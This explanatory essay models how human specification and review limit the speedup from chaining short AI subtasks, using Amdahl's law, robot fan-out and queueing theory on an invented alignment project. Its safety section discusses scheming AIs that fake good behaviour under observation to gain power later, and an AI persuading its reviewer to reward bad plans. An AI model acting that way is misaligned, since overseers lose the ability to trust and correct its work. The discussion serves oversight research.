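# Human specification and review as the bottleneck when people chain short AI tasks

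## What is chaining short AI tasks, and why would researchers work that way?

Chaining short AI tasks is a way of running a research project in which a person divides the project into small pieces, gives each piece to an AI system, checks the result and fits it into the whole before going on. Each piece is a *subtask*, which the AI system finishes before a person looks at it. The person who specifies, checks and connects the subtasks is the *human integrator*. The idea matters most in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because some alignment researchers want AI help with their work but distrust AI systems that pursue long projects by themselves. Short subtasks keep a person involved throughout the project, but they also make all the work wait for that person.

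### The working loop

One small alignment experiment is to train a language model to be less sycophantic, so that it stops giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Sycophancy is among the ten faults that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to train out of small models in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents run the experiments from start to finish, but a person could hand over much the same steps one at a time. Suppose the project would take a skilled researcher 100 hours without AI, and she divides it into 25 subtasks of four hours each. The hours below are made up.

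| Stage of the project | Subtasks | Hours of skilled work |
|---|---|---|
| Survey earlier methods | 3 | 12 |
| Compare candidate methods and plan the experiment | 2 | 8 |
| Build the training data | 5 | 20 |
| Write and debug the training code | 4 | 16 |
| Train several versions of the model | 4 | 16 |
| Score them on sycophancy and on general ability | 3 | 12 |
| Test the best one on unseen questions and on a larger model | 2 | 8 |
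| Analyse the results and write them up | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 100 |

In one turn of the loop, the researcher first chooses the next piece of training data the project needs, such as dialogues in which a user states a false belief and gets a correct answer anyway. She writes a *specification*, the written instruction that sets what the subtask should produce and how she will judge it. It might ask for 500 dialogues on medicine, history and arithmetic, in a format the training code can read, with no question copied from a benchmark and no factual error in at least 48 of 50 dialogues she draws at random. She hands this over and waits, or does something else. When the file arrives, she reviews it and notices that every user is polite, whereas real people who are wrong are often annoyed. She fixes this by hand or sends the work back with a sharper specification. Last, she connects the result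 to the rest of the project by putting the file where the training code will find it and noting that the arithmetic dialogues are a bit thin, which may matter in a week. Then she chooses the next piece.

The AI works during the wait, but nearly everything else in the loop takes the researcher's own time. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that human researcher time is the bottleneck in fixing such faults today. They describe a slow loop of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix carries over to new situations without making the model worse at other things.

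### How long is a short task?

*Task length* means the time a skilled person would need to do the subtask unaided. The AI's own running time is usually much shorter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the same measure in its ongoing *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a four-hour subtask in about an hour. Computing time is separate. In the sycophancy experiments, each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

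To get the task lengths in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took a minute, writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models they tested, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

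With a model like that, anyone who wanted AI help on a 100-hour project had to cut it up. By 2026, models could handle longer pieces, so working in four-hour pieces had become a choice. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure above 16 hours. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes an attempt to automate small safety projects with a *scaffold*, software around a model that splits work and passes results between runs. On relatively straightforward projects, the system completed chunks that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks.

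Chaining short tasks can be sensible for reliability alone. A model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 80% at roughly three to four hours. Retrying also has limited benefit. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most research lacks. Redwood Research's biggest obstacle was poor judgement, with AIs making somewhat bad choices or thinking a result was good when it wasn't. A person who checks the work every four hours will catch some of these mistakes early.

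### The safety motive

A second reason to keep tasks short, even with a very capable AI, is the fear of *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training or under observation in order to gain power for its own aims later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term for AIs that fake good behaviour during training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies it more broadly to any AI that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, in training or out of it. The broader definition fits a research assistant better, since a researcher fears sabotage of her current experiment.

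Carlsmith's argument for short tasks concerns the goals an AI develops in training. Training is divided into episodes, and the model gets a score for its activity in each one. An AI that wants only a good score in the current episode has nothing to gain from cooperating now so that it can seize power later, but an AI that cares about what happens after the episode might. Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care beyond the episode. He therefore asks, in section 2.2.4.3 of his report, whether alignment research needs AIs with long-term goals at all.

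In many cases, he thinks, research doesn't require an AI with long-term goals. An AI could write research papers while people and other AIs supervise it over fairly short periods. It could also suggest and run short experiments, look through code for bugs, or attack a system in brief security tests. The person who combines the results can do the long-term thinking, including about whether a proposal might do harm decades from now.

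Making AI safe could require long, difficult plans that no human could devise. Carlsmith argues that people might get such plans without building the superhuman long-term planner they fear, because a person may be able to recognise a good next step without being able to think of it. His toy example is someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. She asks an AI for a plan, and then for further steps as events unfold. Suppose that the AI cares only about the reward she gives for the step it has just proposed, that it is not powerful enough to take control of the reward, and that she can tell a good step from a bad one. The AI's best way to get rewarded is then to propose steps that really do lead to the billion, even though it doesn't want anything as far off as a year. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a succession of distinct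 agents, each optimising over a very short time. He also points out that if the AI can talk her into rewarding bad plans, it will produce plans that look good but don't work, which wastes money but is a milder failure than an AI planning to take over.

Much depends on whether the researcher can recognise good work. The researcher with the sycophancy project may be unable to invent a training method, but she can check whether the model does better on questions it wasn't trained on. An analysis is harder to judge. A commenter on Carlsmith's later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) observed that if an AI reports a gap in a paper, a person can usually confirm the gap, but if the AI reports that the paper is fine, she can't confirm that nothing is missing. That seems right, and it means that review takes longest where the work is most conceptual.

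Giving four-hour subtasks to a model trained on month-long projects does not change that model's goals. Short subtasks make a short-horizon AI good enough for the job, but someone has to train one. With any other model, the researcher can still check the work often, which is useful but is a different protection from the one Carlsmith describes.

Carlsmith himself lists four grounds for staying pessimistic:

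- The long-term tasks that safety requires may be so hard that people cannot even check them.
- Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to build one that cares only about the short term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. He thinks this worry is correct, and software that connects short tasks automatically is one place where it could come true.
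- The method may not be competitive with simply training AIs for long-horizon goals.

Carlsmith expects that people may well train the long-horizon systems anyway. By 2025 he was also relying less on the alternative. In the comments on the later essay, he wrote that "very little rests on the idea that you can get by with myopic AIs", where "myopic" means short-sighted in the sense above.

This discussion focuses on competitiveness, partly because it can be measured. Suppose the researcher uses short AI subtasks to finish her 100-hour project in 30 hours. That is a good result by her own standards, but if another group gives the whole project to one long-running AI and has a usable result the next morning, her method is a safety measure that slows work considerably, and groups in a hurry will be tempted to drop it.

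### What gets lost when work is cut up

Some of that burden comes from dividing the project into short tasks. A commenter on the post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on the forum LessWrong, proposed a thought experiment in which an unlimited supply of people each work on the project for T hours and then leave for good. The commenter asked how large T must be for them to finish it.

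For some work, T is very small. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example at the other extreme is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A series of people working without that knowledge would keep repeating each other's mistakes.

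Large projects can have a small T. The commenter's example is rewriting an existing program when both the original and a set of tests are available. A newcomer picks a failing test, looks at how the original behaves, writes the missing part and runs the tests to check that nothing else broke. People working this way for a few days each could plausibly finish a job that would take one person months or longer. The commenter expected the result to be ugly, with many errors in the parts the tests don't cover, and thought that AI rewrites were failing in about the same way.

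The essay's author largely accepted this but wanted to cap total labour at about 100 times what the job would normally need, because an unlimited number of helpers could finish almost any task, however inefficiently. He added that AIs may be better than people at this kind of relay because they pick up the state of a project very quickly if someone has written it down clearly. He was "pretty uncertain" how much heavily divided work can achieve on the tasks that matter. One reader of the Redwood Research blog guessed, with low confidence, that most tasks could be split into eight-hour pieces, though neither this guess nor the author's views are based on measurements.

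Some evidence suggests how much context helps. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The set of fixes was small, and the gap would probably shrink on longer jobs, since these were brief and the maintainers already knew the code well. But an AI that starts each subtask fresh lacks context, as the contractors did, and the AI agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

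In the sycophancy project, scoring a finished model on a benchmark needs almost no context. But if the sycophancy score improves while the arithmetic score drops, whoever investigates needs to know that the arithmetic dialogues were thin and which version of the model was trained on them. The researcher can spend time writing this into the specification, or she can give the AI a longer task that includes finding it out, which leaves her more to review at the end.

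The total human time then depends on how long each subtask takes the researcher and how many subtasks there are. The time per subtask can be small when the work is easy to check. The guidance for Redwood Research's large software projects took one to two hours to write, for what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, and much of it was reusable. Nobody should expect that ratio in research that calls for judgement. If each of the 25 subtasks takes half an hour of the researcher's time, the project takes 12.5 hours of it. If she cuts the same project into one-hour pieces and still spends half an hour on each, the total is 50 hours, and a faster AI can't reduce that while she works through the pieces alone. Pieces of 20 hours would mean only five handovers, but she could hardly review 20 hours of work in 30 minutes. Part of the human time per subtask is fixed, and part grows with the amount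 of work to check.

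## How does Amdahl's law apply when the slow part is a person?

Computer designers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some of them expected the next big gains in speed to come from sharing work among many processors. Amdahl (1967) argued against this. He wrote that for about ten years, roughly 40% of the instructions that computers ran had gone on managing data. This work seemed to be sequential, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. If a fifth of the work stays sequential, the whole job can go at most five times faster, even if everything else takes no time. If the share falls to a seventh, the limit is seven times. Amdahl concluded that designers waste their effort on parallel processing unless they also speed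 up sequential processing by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper has no equations. Other people later built the formula now known as Amdahl's law, as Végh (2017) points out in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*. Végh adds that the law holds for any activity with a part that can run in parallel, including activities unrelated to computers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to work with AI, with AI agents in place of the processors and human judgement as the part that stays sequential.

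### The plain formula

Suppose a project takes one person one unit of time, and people keep a share *d* of the work for themselves. Their share still takes time *d*. AI does the other 1 − *d*, and if it works *a* times as fast as a person, it needs (1 − *d*)/*a*. The speedup *S* is the time without AI divided by the time with it:

S = 1 / (d + (1 − d)/a)

In the sycophancy project, suppose the researcher now keeps 10 of the 100 hours, for choosing the training method and deciding what the results mean, and hands the other 90 to an AI that works 20 times as fast as she does. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the project. With *d* = 0.10 and *a* = 20, the delegated work takes 4.5 hours and the whole project takes 14.5, for a speedup of 6.9. An AI that worked 100 times as fast as she does would raise the speedup to 9.2. The speedup would stay below 10 however fast the AI was, because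 her own 10 hours don't shrink.

An AI that is 20 times as fast is quicker than METR's "several times faster" suggests, but much slower than the 90 times that *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports for OpenAI's GPT-5. That figure compares the model's running time with the time human experts need for the same professional tasks. Above 20, the exact speedup matters less and less, while *d* matters a great deal. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman) gives an extreme case from biomedical research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Much of the other 95% is spent waiting for grants, approvals and mice, which delays the project without taking up anyone's thinking time. Work on small language models involves less of this waiting, but it still has to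 wait for training runs, which the example leaves out.

### What delegation adds

The calculation so far assumes that handing over work takes none of the researcher's time, but in practice each subtask takes some. The handoff time *c* is the time she spends writing the specification, switching her attention and filing the result, and it is the same whatever the subtask's length. The review share *r* is her checking time as a fraction of the task length *L*.

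A single subtask therefore takes up *c* for the handoff, *rL* for review, and *L*/*a* while the AI runs and she waits. A project of *H* hours contains (1 − *d*)*H*/*L* subtasks. Multiplying the time per subtask by the number of subtasks, and adding the *dH* hours she keeps, gives the total time:

dH + (1 − d)H × (c/L + r + 1/a)

Dividing *H* by this total gives the speedup, and *H* cancels out:

S = 1 / (d + (1 − d)(c/L + r + 1/a))

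Everything inside the last bracket is a cost per hour of delegated work:

- *c*/*L* is the time spent on handoffs. It halves whenever the subtasks double in length.
- *r* is the time spent on review. Longer subtasks don't reduce it, because the total amount of work to check stays the same.
- 1/*a* is the time the AI needs. The formula assumes that the researcher does nothing useful meanwhile, though she could start another subtask.

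If *c* and *r* are zero, this reduces to Amdahl's formula. Delegating creates some of the sequential work here, whereas in the textbook version all of it exists before anyone adds a processor. When the researcher works alone, she doesn't write specifications, and her 100 hours already include the checking she does as she goes.

Computers have a version of this problem too. Végh notes that people applying Amdahl's law usually assume, mostly without saying so, that controlling the parallel work takes no time. In his example, control time and pieces of unequal length cut the speedup from 2 to about 1.4. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do the work of about 1.8, because they would sometimes have to wait for each other. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the start-to-finish speedups of AI agent teams with Amdahl's limit. Tasks made up mostly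 of dependent steps gained almost nothing from more agents, and even highly parallel tasks stayed significantly below the limit.

The closest comparison is with a chip whose main processor sends calculations to groups of helper processors. *Optimizing Offload Performance in Heterogeneous MPSoCs* (2024) describes a basic design in which the overhead grew with every group added, while each group had less to do. Above four groups, the overhead started to dominate. Letting the main processor send instructions to all the groups at once made the overhead constant. A researcher can do something similar when one specification serves many subtasks, as with the reusable guidance in Redwood Research's software projects. When each subtask needs its own judgement about what to ask for, she has to repeat the handoff work every time.

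### The 100-hour project again

Let the handoff cost be 6 minutes and the review share 0.10, both invented, with *d* and *a* as before. A one-hour subtask then takes up 15 minutes: six for the handoff, six for review and three of waiting. A four-hour subtask takes 30 minutes of the researcher's own time, the same half hour as in the earlier example. Only the task length changes from row to row here:

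| Task length | Handoffs (hours) | Review (hours) | Waiting for AI (hours) | Work she keeps (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 36.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | 9.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 hours | 2.3 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 hours | 1.1 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 24.6 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 4.3 |

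The plain formula gives a 6.9-fold speedup, and no task length comes close to achieving it. With one-hour subtasks, the researcher still works 28 hours herself, 18 of them on work created by delegating.

Very short subtasks are worse than useless. Delegating saves time only if *c* + *rL* + *L*/*a* is less than *L*, and solving for *L* gives the break-even length:

L = c / (1 − r − 1/a)

With the example's numbers, the break-even length is 6 minutes divided by 0.85, or about 7 minutes. A five-minute job would take 6.75 minutes to delegate. If she cut all 90 hours into five-minute pieces, the project would take 131.5 hours, nearly a third longer than doing it alone. Shoaib Bin Altaf and Wood (2015) warn of the same effect in chip design in *LogCA*, where the overhead of sending a calculation to a specialised processor sometimes outweighs the gain. The break-even length rises in proportion to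 the handoff time. If a subtask is hard to describe and the handoff takes an hour, the subtask must be longer than about 71 minutes for delegating to save time.

Lengthening the subtasks helps a lot at first. Going from 15 minutes to one hour saves 27 hours. Going from one hour to eight saves about 8 more, and lengthening them further can save only about one more hour. Handoffs and review take equal time when *L* equals *c*/*r*, which is one hour in this example. Beyond that length, review takes more of her time than handoffs do, and longer subtasks don't reduce review time.

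Longer subtasks could even make review harder. The formula holds the review share constant, but mistakes may be harder to trace in eight hours of work than in four. A rise in the review share from 10% to just 11.25% would cancel the time saved by moving from four-hour to eight-hour subtasks. Moving from one hour to eight would still save time unless the share rose above 18.75%. So the case for lengthening very short subtasks to moderately short ones is fairly robust, but the benefit of going further depends on how well the researcher can check long pieces of work.

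A faster AI doesn't help much either. With one-hour subtasks, an infinitely fast AI would save only the 4.5 hours of waiting, so the project would take 28 hours, a speedup of 3.6. Cutting each handoff from six minutes to three would save the same amount, as would halving the review share. This fits Amdahl's advice to the designers and suggests that once AI is about 20 times as fast as a person, a better template for specifications can save as much time as a better model. AI speed matters more when the AI is slow. If it were only four times as fast as the researcher, the one-hour case would take 50.5 hours and the speedup would drop to 2.0.

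### Review and failed work

A review share of 10% may be too low. For the 220 tasks in its public set, *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al.) puts the average time an expert needs at 404 minutes and the time to assess an AI's version at 109 minutes, a review share of 27%. With that share, the one-hour case would take 47.8 hours, for a speedup of 2.1, and subtasks of unlimited length would raise the speedup only to 2.6. The 109 minutes are a rough stand-in, because they come from graders who were ranking pieces of work against each other. A researcher checking work she requested herself might be quicker.

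Patwardhan and colleagues also count failures, which the formula for the sycophancy project leaves out. In their calculation, an expert waits for the AI, reviews what it produced and, if that isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. Experts preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time, and the calculation treats the other 61% as failures. This reduces the 90-fold advantage in raw speed to a speedup of 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, trying the AI once gives a speedup of 0.87, so the expert would have been faster working alone.

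Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rule is harsh on them. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing versions, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore recalculates the GPT-5 result without assuming how long failures take to fix. In the best case, every version is usable immediately, and the expert spends time only on waiting and review. The speedup is then at most 3.6, or 3.7 if the AI took no time at all. Lijo describes this limit as Amdahl's law applied to a person.

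Failures would slow the sycophancy project in the same way. If a tenth of the one-hour subtasks failed and the researcher redid them by hand, she would lose another nine hours, and her speedup would drop from 3.1 to 2.4.

She could also raise the speedup to 4.3 by skipping review, which would cut the one-hour case to 23.5 hours, but a speedup means little unless the work is about as good as it would have been without AI. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use AI to draft a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the original filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to save more time, but someone will have to deal with the wrong figures later. Lijo argues for timing the whole job until someone uses the result, and for counting the errors that get through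 alongside the time saved. This advice suits research, where an unchecked file of training data can lead to days of lost work when the model trained on it starts getting arithmetic wrong.

### Three meanings of speedup

People use "speedup" to mean at least three different things, and a project can do well on one and badly on another.

The formula measures the **reduction in elapsed time**. With one-hour subtasks, the sycophancy project takes 32.5 hours instead of 100, which is 3.1 times faster. This is the relevant number if another group is racing to the same result with a long-running AI.

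**Fewer human hours** means the project takes less of the researcher's own time. She works for 28 hours and waits for the other 4.5, so by this measure the gain is 3.6-fold. A slower AI changes the elapsed time but not her hours of work. With the AI that is only four times as fast, the project finishes just twice as soon, but she still works 28 hours and can do something else during the other 22.5. An alignment team short of researchers might not mind the wait.

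Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a related ratio: the human work an AI takes over divided by the human time spent specifying the task, answering the AI's questions and reviewing the result. For the one-hour subtasks, this is 90 hours divided by 18, or 5. It is higher than the speedup of 3.6 because it leaves out the 10 hours of work the researcher keeps. Loosmore's separate ratio for the AI's running time is 20 here. Someone could therefore truthfully describe the same project as 20, 5, 3.6 or 3.1 times faster.

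**More output** means getting more done in the same time. Liang points to Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's. Amdahl's law describes how soon a job of fixed size can finish, whereas Gustafson's assumes that people with more processors take on bigger jobs. The researcher might spend her full 100 hours on the project and use the AI to try many more training methods. Suppose she still keeps 10 hours for herself and the extra work needs no extra direction. If delegation took no time, 90 hours of AI time would produce 1,800 hours' worth of skilled work, and her total output would be about 18 times what she could do alone. But each one-hour subtask takes 15 minutes, so her 90 hours produce only 360 hours' worth, and her total output is 3.7 times as large. Taking on more work gets a computer around Amdahl's limit because the sequential part stays small while the job grows. It helps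 the researcher much less because every extra subtask needs its own handoff and review.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker with fixed hours who spends a set time starting each project and then chooses how long to review the AI's output. The number of projects she completes is her hours divided by the setup and review time per project. Even if the AI is so reliable that review isn't worth the time, setup still limits how many she can do. A more capable AI lets her review less and finish more projects successfully if she judges its capability correctly. If she overestimates it, she reviews too little, and over some range of capability a better AI leaves her with fewer successful projects. Qi and Wang did not measure this in real workers, but the model gives a reason to count only the projects that succeed.

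## How many AI tasks can one person keep running, and what does waiting for review cost?

The researcher could start another subtask while the AI works, instead of sitting idle as she has so far. Robotics researchers studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to direct several robots at once, for example to search for disaster victims.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave the name *fan-out* to the number of robots one person can run effectively. They worked it out from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress while its operator ignores it. *Interaction effort* is roughly the time she must spend on the robot before she can ignore it again. If each robot takes up a quarter of her time, she can run four, so fan-out is the inverse of the share of her time that one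 robot needs:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) expresses this as one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction effort. In its example, the operator can ignore a robot for three times as long as she needs to redirect it, so she can attend to three others in that time and run four in total. The paper treats the result as an upper bound, and only for identical, independent robots.

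In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* replaced the formula with activity time divided by interaction time, where activity time is how long the robot is doing something useful. A car moves while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so its activity time equals its neglect time and the "plus one" drops out.

Like the factory robot, the AI does no work on a subtask while the researcher writes its specification or reads its result. The original formula therefore gives the number of subtasks she can have open, including the one she is attending to, while the 2004 version gives the number the AI is working on at any moment.

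In the sycophancy project, a one-hour subtask takes the AI 3 minutes and needs 12 minutes of the researcher's attention, so fan-out is 1 + 3/12, or 1.25. On average, while she works on one subtask, the AI is running another a quarter of the time. She can't keep up with even two open subtasks. If she hands the first to the AI and spends 12 minutes on the second, the AI will have finished the first nine minutes before she returns to it.

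Longer subtasks barely change this. The AI finishes a four-hour subtask in 12 minutes, but the researcher needs 30 minutes to specify and review it, so the fan-out is 1.4. Fan-out stays below 1.5 however long the subtasks get, because each hour of skilled work takes the AI 3 minutes to do and the researcher 6 minutes to review. To keep ten four-hour subtasks open, she would have to specify and review each one in 80 seconds.

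Overlapping the work still saves some time. If she always has another subtask to turn to, she avoids the 4.5 hours of waiting and the project takes 28 hours, a speedup of 3.6 instead of 3.1. Overlap saves more time when the AI is slow. With an AI only four times as fast as she is, fan-out is 2.25, and working on other subtasks during the waits cuts the project from 50.5 hours to the same 28.

A high fan-out is not a goal in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can increase a robot's neglect time just by slowing the robot down. Waiting for machines has the same effect in research. A one-hour subtask that also included a 30-minute training run would take 33 minutes and have a fan-out of 3.75, but only because the run adds waiting time.

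The robot studies also give reasons to expect a lower fan-out than the formula predicts. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run before getting stuck, but operators left them alone for less time than that, stepping in early when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot to cope. Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, since the operator has to decide which one needs attention and remember what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining this context was "probably" the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

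### Dependent subtasks and a second reviewer

Extra robots don't help when there is nothing for them to do. A third robot won't speed up a search with two targets. The same limit applies to research when one subtask needs the result of another. For example, a researcher can't score a model before training it.

These dependencies cause long delays when a second person has to review the work. Suppose a colleague must approve every AI result before anyone builds on it, and each approval takes two hours to arrive. The researcher's own work stays the same, but if each of the 90 one-hour subtasks depends on the one before, the waits add 180 hours. The project then takes 212.5 hours, more than twice as long as if she did everything alone.

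Most projects include some subtasks that don't depend on each other. The medical dialogues don't depend on the arithmetic dialogues, for example, so the colleague can have both in the queue at once. The remaining delay comes from the longest chain of subtasks that must be done in order because each needs the previous result. If that chain has 20 subtasks, the waits add 40 hours, for a total of 72.5 hours and a speedup of 1.4.

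This total depends on the order in which she starts the subtasks. It assumes that she finishes the other 70 first and then has nothing to do while she waits. If she starts the long chain immediately and fits all her other work into the gaps, the project could take as little as 45 hours, a speedup of 2.2. She probably can't reach that, because she has to choose the training method before the chain starts and interpret the results after it ends.

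The wait for approval works like a very large handoff cost, because it is the same for a short subtask as for a long one. The table shows what happens if every subtask depends on the one before and approval always takes two hours:

| Task length | Hours without second review | Hours waiting for approval | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32.5 | 180.0 | 212.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 hours | 25.8 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 1.4 |
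| 8 hours | 24.6 | 22.5 | 47.1 | 2.1 |

Moving from four-hour to eight-hour subtasks saves about one hour without the second reviewer, but almost 24 hours with the reviewer. Slow approval therefore gives the researcher a strong reason to delegate longer subtasks, which conflicts with keeping tasks short for safety.

An agent can spend less time waiting if it asks its questions earlier. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several AI agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent that lacks information can search existing records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it has other work to do, it can be better off asking sooner, because the person may answer while it continues. In the sycophancy project, while an agent is still writing the polite dialogues, it could ask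 whether some users should be annoyed.

In the model, no ranking based on each task separately can always pick the best question to answer first, because every answer delays the other waiting tasks. Wang and colleagues' scheduling method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the system is given the probability that a search will succeed.

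### Why queues get long near full load

If a review takes six minutes, most of a two-hour wait must come from the queue. The simplest standard model of a queue, known as M/M/1, gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

Load is the share of the reviewer's working time spent on reviews. At 50% load, the average wait equals one review time. It rises to 4 review times at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If reviews take six minutes, a task waits an average of 24 minutes at 80% load and 114 minutes at 95%. Including the review itself, the total is half an hour at 80% and two hours at 95%.

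The wait grows so quickly because the reviewer needs spare time to catch up after a busy spell. Someone who can do ten reviews an hour has room for two more an hour at 80% load, but only half a review more at 95%. If five extra requests arrive together, she needs about two and a half hours to clear them at 80% load and ten hours at 95%, and another busy spell may well start before she finishes.

With a half-hour approval time, approvals would add 10 hours instead of 40 to the sycophancy project's chain of 20 subtasks, and the speedup would be 2.4 instead of 1.4. The reviewer would do 8 reviews an hour instead of 9.5. Keeping reviewers fully busy can therefore delay the people who depend on them by more than the extra reviews justify.

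The model makes several assumptions:

- One reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive.
- Requests arrive at random times, at a steady average rate that doesn't fall when the queue is long.
- Review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution).
- Nobody withdraws a request, and the load has stayed the same for long enough that the averages have settled.

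If every review took exactly the same time, the average waits would halve, to 2 review times at 80% load and 9.5 at 95%. If results arrived in batches, for example after agents had worked overnight, the waits would be longer. The model fits a colleague who reviews for many people better than it fits the researcher checking her own subtasks, because the researcher can hold off on starting new subtasks when results pile up.

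Small additions to a busy reviewer's work can therefore cause long delays. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey in which 55% of 299 respondents said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had generated. Handling it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week, or 4% of a 40-hour week. In the queue model, raising a reviewer's load from 91% to 95% almost doubles the average wait, from 10 review times to 19.

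### What switching between agents costs

Most people who use coding agents run only one or two at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* uses 30 days of data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two agents running, 11.4% had three, and 4.7% had four or more.

METR (2026) found similar numbers when it analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. While at least one session was active, six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents. The seventh averaged at least 2.32 and had the largest estimated time savings. This doesn't show that running more agents caused the savings, and METR warns that the extra tasks people run in parallel may be less valuable.

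These averages are close to the fan-out of 1.25 to 1.5 in the sycophancy project. The match is partly luck, since the project's numbers are invented, but low fan-out is one plausible reason people stop at one or two agents. Inexperience is another, and some people run far more. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who had a lot of practice with parallel agents. They most commonly ran three sessions at once, and one had handed small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions.

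All 14 described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. Some returned to a session and found it had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't noticed. One forgot what they had asked an agent to do in another window. Another found that reconciling agents' overlapping changes to the same code took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

In the sycophancy project, overlapping one-hour subtasks saves three minutes of waiting on each, so the gain disappears if switching back and forth takes the researcher three extra minutes per subtask. With four-hour subtasks, the break-even point is 12 extra minutes. One mistake that takes half a day to fix would use up nearly all of the 4.5 hours she saved.

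Better tools can make it easier to switch between tasks. Long and colleagues built one that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a record of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 of the company's developers. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete a matching set without it. Half used the tool first.

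| Measure (averages per person) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling of control over the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The developers finished tasks 63% faster and found switching much less disruptive. They also felt slightly more in control and thought they had redirected agents slightly better, but both differences could easily be chance. The experiment left out code review, so it shows that a good interface can make tracking and switching easier, but not that people can check more work. The tool lowered something like the formula's handoff cost, but the experiment didn't test the review share.

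Developers also reduce these problems by preparing better. Park (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and then looked at public Reddit discussions. Developers concentrated their effort on planning and turned instructions they kept repeating into reusable material.

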